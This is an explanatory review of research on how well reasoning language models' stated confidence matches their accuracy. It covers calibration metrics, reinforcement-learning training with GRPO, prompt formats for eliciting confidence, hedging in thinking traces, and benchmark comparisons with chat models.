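# Calibration and stated confidence in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

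## Calibration, stated confidence and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in a thinking trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made such models well known. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, and the models do much better than their predecessors on mathematics and science problems. When asked, a reasoning model will also state how sure it is of an answer, for example "90%" or "almost certain". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, as opposed to confidence computed from a model's internal probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Published studies disagree on whether reasoning models are well calibrated and on whether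 reinforcement learning improves or worsens their calibration.

Calibration matters because people and software use confidence to decide which answers to trust. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure whether the road is clear. Similarly, a diagnostic system with low confidence should hand the patient over to a doctor. Accuracy alone does not make this possible. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical triage models that make equally many mistakes. One gives low confidence to most of its mistakes, so a clinician can review those cases. The other gives the same strong confidence to everything, so a life-threatening case may wait in the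 queue behind a routine one. The second model is dangerous because it is overconfident, meaning that its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

One reason to use a model's written confidence rather than its internals is that many commercial models return only text. Another is that a written confidence refers to the claim itself, whereas the probabilities of individual words can be high even when the claim is false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". A language model may give every word in it a high probability because each follows naturally from the one before.

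### Three measures of stated confidence

Guo and colleagues defined perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence:

$$P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A hundred answers at 0.8 should contain eighty right ones. No finite test can check the condition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

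$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and lower is better. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It takes each stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$ (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and averages the squared difference, so lower is again better:

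$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC concerns order only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

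To see how the three work, suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states its confidence as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in the bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. For the Brier score, the three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. At 0.7, the two right answers contribute 0.09 each and the two wrong ones 0.49 each. At 0.4, the right answer contributes 0.36 and the wrong one 0.16. The total is 2.52, so the mean over the ten answers is about 0.25. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and the same confidence in 8. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625.

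Two other hypothetical models get the same six questions right. One states 60% confidence in every answer, which equals its overall accuracy. The other states 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed confidences, as above | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

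The measures disagree about which model is best. The constant model has the best ECE and Brier score of the three, although its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Just Ask for Calibration* with a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE. The 95/85 model is badly overconfident on its mistakes and comes last on two measures, but a user who noticed the pattern could use its confidence to separate every right answer from every wrong one.

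*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, ordinary chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was not, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. This raised their AUROC, but their Brier score stayed poor.

The right measure depends on how the confidence is used. Someone who reads "70%" and wants to know what to bet needs low ECE. Someone who practises selective answering, which means using only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold, needs confidence that ranks correct answers above wrong ones. With the mixed model, a threshold of 0.9 keeps four of the ten answers and cuts the error rate from 40% to 25%. No threshold helps with the constant model, because every threshold keeps either all the answers or none. The Brier score combines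 calibration and ranking, so it is a reasonable single summary but a poor way to diagnose what went wrong. It is also a proper scoring rule, which matters later when the score becomes a training reward.

ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten answers of the mixed model go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.72 against an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.12 because the underconfidence at 0.4 now cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. For this reason, *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reported a version of the error in which every bin holds the same number of answers. The two versions mostly agreed closely in its data. Small test sets are a harder problem. The paper's mathematics test was two years of the AIME, an American school competition with thirty questions a year. Running each set five times gives 300 answers but only sixty different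 problems.

### How better answers lower the error

If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE, the usual headline measure of calibration, is 0.60 when 30% of its answers are right and 0.05 when 85% are right. Its Brier score also falls, from 0.57 to 0.13. But its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the model has learned nothing about when it is wrong. This effect of accuracy complicates the study of reasoning models throughout, because the training that is supposed to change their confidence also makes them more accurate.

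Xiong and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, improved its ECE but made its stated confidence worse for finding mistakes. When asked for an answer and a confidence straight away, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. When asked to reason first, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE fell to 0.064, the gap between 100% and 93.6%. But identical confidences cannot rank right answers above wrong ones, so the AUROC was 0.5.

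The link between accuracy, ECE and average confidence holds in general, and it gives a simple bound. Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the signed gaps in the bins, and a sum of signed gaps can never exceed the sum of their sizes:

$$\bar{c} - \text{acc} \;=\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| \;=\; \text{ECE}$$

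So mean confidence $\bar{c}$ is at most accuracy plus ECE, with equality when no bin is underconfident. In the ten-answer example, the bound is 0.60 + 0.16 = 0.76 and the actual mean is 0.72. The difference comes from the two answers at 0.4, where the model was underconfident. If both had been wrong, accuracy would have been 0.50 and ECE 0.22, which add up to the mean of 0.72.

The bound is useful because papers often report accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. In the AIME results of Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, got 9.67% of answers right with an ECE of 0.752, so its mean confidence was at most 85%. A version of the same model fine-tuned to imitate the thinking traces of DeepSeek-R1 got 65.7% right with an ECE of 0.240, so its mean confidence was at most 90%. If both models were overconfident throughout, as the chat model probably was given that it failed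 nine times in ten, then mean confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 56. In that case, the whole fall in ECE came from the rise in accuracy. However, a rise in accuracy at constant confidence doesn't explain why AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813.

The bound requires accuracy and ECE to be computed from the same answers. For factual questions, Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only over the questions that a model attempted, so the accuracy to add is the accuracy on those questions, not overall accuracy. The bound also requires ECE to average the absolute values of the gaps. Tian and colleagues described their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, and the bound does not hold in this form for a mean of squared gaps.

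Researchers can keep the accuracy effect out of a comparison by reporting AUROC beside ECE, as most now do, or by choosing questions on which the models are about equally accurate. Yoon and colleagues did the latter by including trivia questions, where thinking at length adds little to accuracy. Both methods are imperfect. AUROC also depends on the question set, since a mixture of very easy and very hard questions is easier to rank than a set of uniform difficulty.

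### Chat models before 2025

Language models were overconfident before reasoning models existed. Xiong and colleagues tested five models from 2020–2023 on eight sets of questions about subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggested they may have been imitating how people write about confidence. Average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. Stated confidence was also poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.627 for GPT-4 and between 0.51 and 0.57 for the other four models. Better prompts lowered the ECE, but Xiong and colleagues attributed much of this to higher accuracy, as the stated values stayed in the same narrow range.

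Tian and colleagues studied prompting in the same year and got a more encouraging result, which is compatible with this one. They compared written confidence with the model's own probabilities, which they estimated by sampling ten answers to each question. For GPT-3.5 on the trivia set TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.140 with the estimated probabilities and 0.068 with a written one. Asking for two guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.050. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the same three figures were 0.451, 0.389 and 0.361. Written confidence was often better calibrated than the estimated probabilities, but it was still poorly calibrated on questions designed to mislead.

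Tian and colleagues also suggested that the chat models' internal probabilities were so poor because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. This objective favours putting most of the probability on the preferred answer, and it has no term for matching probabilities to how often each answer is right. In their tests on Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, this training generally worsened the calibration of the internal probabilities. Reasoning models are trained with a different reward, so the finding does not necessarily apply to them, but it is why many people expected their training to worsen calibration too.

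### The kinds of model under comparison

Studies of reasoning models compare four kinds, which differ in what happened after the initial training on large amounts of text.

Instruction-tuned models are the ordinary chat models. Developers fine-tune them on example responses and then apply general reinforcement learning, mainly so that they follow instructions and behave acceptably. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are the usual examples.

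Developers make a distilled reasoning model by fine-tuning a smaller model to reproduce the thinking traces of a stronger reasoning model, with no reinforcement learning on the smaller model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the R1-Distill models were trained on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long reasoning chains from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1.

Correctness-only RL is reinforcement learning whose reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 was trained this way, as were two smaller models that are especially useful for research because comparing each with its starting point comes close to isolating the effect of the reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B started from the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and was trained on coding, while Skywork-OR1-32B started from the 32-billion-parameter one and was trained on mathematics. Comparing DeepSeek-R1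 with DeepSeek-V3 isolates the effect less well because, as Zeng and colleagues pointed out, R1 is not a direct continuation of V3.

Hybrid models can respond with or without long reasoning. In Qwen3, also from Alibaba, inserting an empty thinking block at the start of the response turns the long reasoning off. Researchers can therefore hold the weights fixed and change only whether the model thinks. This comparison gives some evidence about the effect of thinking but little about the effect of training, since both modes come from the same training.

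### Correctness-only RL and GRPO

Correctness-only RL, which most papers call RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), trains on questions with known answers. The model writes a thinking trace and a final answer, and a program called the verifier returns a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 if it is not. Over many questions, the updates make token sequences that led to a 1 more probable and those that led to a 0 less probable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a full response into the reasoning $r$, the answer $a$ and the stated confidence $c$. The correctness-only reward depends only on $a$, so a wrong answer receives 0 whether the stated confidence is 10% or 99%. Rewards that include $c$ were added later.

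The common algorithm for this training is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A bare reward of 1 or 0 tells an algorithm little, because a right answer to an easy question is no achievement. The older method PPO, Proximal Policy Optimization, therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Each response gets an advantage, its reward relative to the others:

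$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so success counts for more on hard questions and failure counts for more on easy ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the advantage, clips the change to limit the size of each step, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). Because the advantage is entirely relative, GRPO usually needs many more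 samples per question than PPO (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), but it saves the memory that the value model would occupy.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the tokens of any stated confidence. Both "95%" and "55%" therefore become more probable after a right answer. When the confidence comes last, it cannot affect whether the answer is right, so for any given piece of reasoning the updates do not, on average, favor one number over another. If stated confidence does shift during training, the cause must be less direct, such as changes in the reasoning that precedes the number or changes to weights that the reasoning and the number share.

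## Ways of asking a model how confident it is

Some prompts ask a model to give its confidence as a number or label along with its answer, and others ask about the answer in a second turn. Researchers can also compute confidence from the model's token probabilities or from the agreement among repeated answers. The choice of prompt or method can greatly change the measured calibration. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.324 under one prompt and 0.551 under another.

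### Numbers, labels and second turns

The method that takes the least compute is to ask for a number with the answer. Zeng and colleagues used the instruction "Provide your best guess along with a confidence score (0% to 100%)." Their prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and showed a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. The method adds only a few tokens and needs only the text of the reply, so it works on any model. It also seems to have little effect on accuracy, which stayed close to the figures in earlier work. However, most models struggled to give a code snippet and a confidence in the same reply, so the researchers left code out of the study. A common variant asks for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 instead of a percentage.

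Some prompts have the model choose a verbal label instead of giving a number. Yoon and colleagues offer ten labels, each with a range of probabilities, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The model writes only the label, and the researchers treat it as the middle of its range, so "Almost certain" counts as 95%. Since no model can state 100%, an overconfident one looks slightly better calibrated.

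The same prompt tells the model to assess its confidence step by step before it picks a label. Several reasoning models skipped this step. Yoon and colleagues read 100 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the model discussed its own confidence in only four. They therefore stopped the model as it was about to close its thinking, inserted a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and let it continue. This requires a second round of generation and the ability to write into the model's output, which a plain chat interface does not offer. The added self-assessment had little effect. ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.042 on TriviaQA and rose from 0.187 to 0.195 on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers. AUROC improved slightly on both.

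In the second-turn method of Zeng and colleagues, the model first answers with no mention of confidence. A second prompt then presents the problem and the model's solution and asks how confident it is in that solution. This requires a second response, and a reasoning model may write another long thinking trace before giving it.

### How much the prompt changes the result

Zeng and colleagues tested eight models on six sets of questions, using three prompts that asked for confidence as a percentage, as a probability or in a second turn. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of six of the models on AIME and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most models answer badly.

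| Model | AIME, percentage | AIME, probability | AIME, second turn | SimpleQA, percentage | SimpleQA, probability | SimpleQA, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.760 | 0.768 | 0.422 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.740 | 0.289 | 0.623 | 0.614 | 0.506 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.076 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
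| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.502 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.551 |

Asking for a percentage rather than a probability makes little difference. The results differed by more than 0.05 in only three of the 48 pairs of model and question set, all on LiveBench's logic puzzles.

The second turn matters much more, and its effect depends on the kind of model. It lowered ECE in 15 of 18 comparisons for the three chat models but raised it in 14 of 18 for the three models trained with correctness-only RL. The two distilled models fell in between. Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on AIME fell mostly because its stated confidence fell. If its accuracy stayed near 11%, its mean confidence was at most 87% when it gave a percentage with the answer and at most 54% in the second turn.

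Some comparisons between models depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. On AIME, the ECE advantage of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B over Qwen2.5-32B shrinks from 0.51 with a percentage to 0.10 in the second turn. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 is much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 under the first prompt and slightly worse under the second-turn prompt. The estimated effect of reinforcement learning can also change sign. DeepCoder-14B has a lower ECE than its distilled starting point on all four reasoning sets when it gives a percentage, but a higher ECE on all four with a second turn, though only by 0.005 to 0.028. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the training method and model size matter more than the prompt. Their table supports this for the large differences on mathematics, but not for the small differences between a distilled model and the same model after further reinforcement learning.

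Yoon and colleagues asked the same questions with different reply formats. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042 with labels and ranges, 0.059 with labels alone, and 0.184 when it wrote a probability directly. The 95% ceiling on labels can account for at most 0.05 of that last rise, so the model must also have chosen higher values when it could write any number. Its AUROC, however, was slightly better with the direct number (0.806 against 0.782). On NonambigQA, the format changed which model had the lower ECE. With labels it was the reasoning model GLM-Z1 (0.209 against 0.246 for its chat counterpart GLM-4), and with direct numbers it was GLM-4 (0.217 against 0.306). GLM-Z1 had the better AUROC in both formats.

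The more elaborate prompts gave inconsistent results. Yoon and colleagues asked four chat models for four candidate answers, each with a confidence, and kept the most confident. This raised ECE in all eight comparisons, although Tian and colleagues had lowered it for GPT-3.5 with a similar prompt. Asking for a confidence after each of four reasoning steps lowered ECE in seven of the eight. Adding a second turn raised it in five of the eight, though it had mostly helped the chat models Tian and colleagues tested. Question difficulty may explain this. The second turn seems to make chat models more cautious, and caution helps most where they fail most often. The chat models in that study got over 70% of the TriviaQA questions right, while the Qwen2.5 models got about 5% of SimpleQA right.

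### The scale and the values models use

Even when a prompt allows any whole number from 0 to 100, models use very few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to questions about general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its replies, and none used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did.

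Dai and Wang then compared a confidence scale of 0 to 20 with the usual 0 to 100. They used meta-d′, a statistic from research on human confidence that measures how well high and low confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, and divided it by d′ to allow for the difficulty of the questions. A ratio of 1 would mean that the confidence lost none of the available information. The 0 to 20 scale gave a higher ratio for all seven models in this test, including GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92) and Llama-3-8B (0.79 against 0.71). These gains are small compared with the differences between models, whose ratios on the 0 to 100 scale ran from 0.62 to 0.92.

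Unusual scales did worse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 cut GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69, because models kept writing numbers near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. Part of the drop on the 60–100 scale may come from the measure itself. Dai and Wang rescaled every confidence to lie between 0 and 1 and counted it as high if it exceeded a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the ordinary scale and 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so it counts as high at the lower cutoff only on the ordinary scale. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the advantage of the 0–20 scale may not hold when a model states its confidence after a long thinking trace.

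Small models can state a confidence that carries no information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a minimal prompt to ask seven chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for a number. Six stated at least 95% confidence in more than 87% of usable replies, and two never gave a low confidence in over 500 trials. Offering ten confidence labels did not help and disrupted the answers, and a small distilled reasoning model failed the same validity test. Yoon and colleagues got useful confidence from ten labels, but they used models of 32 billion parameters and asked them to reason first. The saturation paper's conclusion covers only the written number under this prompt, because the small models did carry information about individual questions that correlated with confidence at 0.50.

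### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can get a model's confidence from its token probabilities without asking how confident it is. For a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. This adds no text, but it needs an interface that returns probabilities. It also works poorly after long thinking, because once the reasoning has reached the answer C, the model will write C with a probability near 1, however weak that reasoning was.

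Methods for reasoning models therefore look at the whole trace. One of them is DeepConf, which Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, use as an estimate of internal confidence. At each position $i$ it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and averages their negative log probabilities:

$$C_D(i) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

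The value is high when the model strongly favors one token, because the other top tokens then have tiny probabilities. With $k = 2$ and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.999 and 0.0001 give 4.6. Gani and colleagues divide the value by 8 and cap it at 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability that the answer is right.

Repeated sampling needs no probabilities, but it multiplies the cost. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared stated confidence with a sampling method called semantic entropy, using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 270 questions. They drew ten short answers to each question with no thinking, had another model group the answers that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy of the groups:

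$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split gives 0.72, and a five-to-five split gives 1. Entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so researchers must convert it to one before they can compute ECE.

| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no thinking | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
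| Stated confidence after about 200 tokens of thinking | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

With the same amount of compute, the entropy was much better at detecting errors, while thinking was much better at producing correct answers. On factual questions alone, the AUROC of the stated confidence was close to that of the entropy (0.84 against 0.89). However, each method was scored on its own answers. The entropy was scored on short guesses, 63% of which were wrong, and the errors that remain after thinking may be harder to detect. Ten samples with full thinking traces would take about ten times as much compute as a normal response from a reasoning model.

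### Hedging words in the thinking trace

Phrases such as "I think" and "wait, maybe" in a thinking trace also express confidence, and a user who reads the trace will take them that way. Gani and colleagues measured whether these phrases match the model's internal confidence. They split each trace into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. These scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings on short texts. They then compared the decisiveness $D$ of each step $s_i$ with an estimate $C$ of internal confidence:

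$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

A step whose wording has a decisiveness of 0.9 and whose internal confidence $C$ is estimated at 0.6 scores 0.7. Gani and colleagues repeated the scoring with three estimates of $C$. The first was DeepConf, and the second was RCC, which combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states and carries forward uncertainty from earlier steps. For the third, they resampled each step ten times from the same preceding text and took the share of new versions consistent with the original.

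For each set of questions, they averaged the scores over the range of confidence that the model used. Most results lay between 0.64 and 0.79. Scores this high don't necessarily show that decisiveness follows internal confidence, because no step can score below 0.7 if both stay between 0.6 and 0.9. Rank correlations across individual steps are more informative. Decisiveness correlated with DeepConf at 0.45, with RCC at 0.21 and with the resampling estimate at 0.16, so hedging follows internal confidence weakly, and how weakly depends on the estimate. Decisiveness also changed much less than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of its AIME questions right with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it got 6% right with a decisiveness of 0.68.

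Imitating long reasoning traces made models hedge more without making them less confident internally. Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness from 0.96 to 0.58, while its RCC confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93. Its faithfulness score under RCC fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The Llama model changed similarly. Neither fine-tuned model had reinforcement learning on reasoning, so these results are evidence only about imitation. Prompts that asked for honest expressions of doubt, which had helped ordinary chat models in earlier work, barely changed the average score for reasoning models.

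Gani and colleagues did not compare the hedging with a final stated number. Yoon and colleagues came closer by having GPT-4.1 remove or rephrase the hedges in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and then asking the model for its answer and confidence. With the edited traces, accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.109 because the model became overconfident, so the final number does depend on the hedges. AUROC also rose, from 0.763 to 0.837. The model now stated almost only 95% or 65%, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%, so the hedges cannot have been its only source of information about errors. Some edits also replaced doubt with a firm claim that the model could rely on, as when "I'm pretty sure it's a Danish order, but I'm not 100% certain" became "It is a Danish order".

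Podolak and Verma gave a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, only the thinking trace, had it predict the final answer, and used the entropy of its prediction as a confidence score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this entropy detected errors about as well as the original model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85). Podolak and Verma concluded that the trace contains almost all of the confidence signal. However, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57 in absolute value, so they often ranked the same answers differently.

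### Which methods measure the same quantity

A percentage, a probability, a label and a second-turn score all estimate the chance that a particular answer is right. Researchers can compare each of them with accuracy, and if they differ on the same answers, at least one is miscalibrated. The computed measures capture other properties. Agreement among samples estimates how often the model would give the same answer again, which equals the chance of being right only if the model gives each answer as often as it is true. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. DeepConf measures how predictable the text is, and decisiveness measures how confident each step sounds. A model can hedge about approaches it abandons and then settle on a sound one, so a final confidence of 95% can be justified even when average decisiveness is low.

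Experiments on models' internals also suggest that the written number does not directly report the other quantities. *Verbal Confidence Saturation* found that token probabilities did not usefully predict the confidence that small models wrote. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence in chat models to a set of internal components that stays much the same across question sets. These components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right.

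A model can be trained to state a confidence based on the agreement among its own samples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, to do this. The planned version lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, partly because a filter had removed the examples with low agreement. A later, unplanned version reached 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance. The later version mainly separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones and does not give a finely graded probability.

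How much a model's stated confidence adds to a computed measure depends on the model and the questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked models to rate the same answers several times and tested how much the ratings improved on a score computed from the geometry of the models' reasoning. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the repeated ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.021 and raised AUROC by 0.112. On the science questions of GPQA, Claude's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.127 and raised AUROC by only 0.006. For Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but raised the computed score's AUROC by only 0.002.

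## Reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts on mathematics and science

Two studies from 2025 compare reasoning models with chat models from the same family, so most of the difference within each pair comes from the later training. In both, the reasoning models had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics and science questions. They also answered more questions correctly, so their lower ECE may partly reflect better answers rather than better-judged confidence.

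### How the studies paired the models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen, Skywork-OR1 and Alibaba's own QwQ share one counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. GLM-Z1 is paired with GLM-4, and LG's EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. The sixth pair is Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, the only pair with identical weights.

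Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets contain short factual questions, and the other four come from splitting the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA into mathematics and everything else. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labels. Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 settings (six models on six sets).

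Zeng and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, they tested a Qwen2.5 chat model, an R1-Distill model, and a third model that continues from the distilled one with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness (DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B). The chat and distilled models were trained separately from the same base model. The researchers also compared the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

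Besides the sixty AIME problems, the questions included 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, 1,500 from SuperGPQA split equally among easy, medium and hard, and 150 logic puzzles from LiveBench. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 in Yoon and colleagues' mathematics and science tests. They stated their confidence as a percentage.

### Accuracy and confidence on AIME

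The table gives the AIME results of Zeng and colleagues. The fifth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the upper limit on the model's mean stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 11.3% | 0.760 | 87% | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 81% | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then RL | 57.7% | 0.222 | 80% | 0.873 |
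| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distilled, then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 23.0% | 0.570 | 80% | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 68.0% | 0.136 | 82% | 0.942 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) falls at every stage of training. DeepSeek-V3's mean stated confidence was at most 80%, and R1's was at most 82%. V3's mean was probably close to 80%, since a model that fails on 77% of the problems has little room to be underconfident. Mean confidence therefore probably rose by about two points at most, while accuracy rose by 45 points. The fall in ECE from 0.570 to 0.136 is about what would happen if V3's confidence stayed the same and its accuracy rose to R1's.

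The same holds for distillation on all four sets of reasoning questions. The distilled model was 11 to 56 points more accurate than the chat model, while the highest possible mean confidence changed by less than 8 points in either direction.

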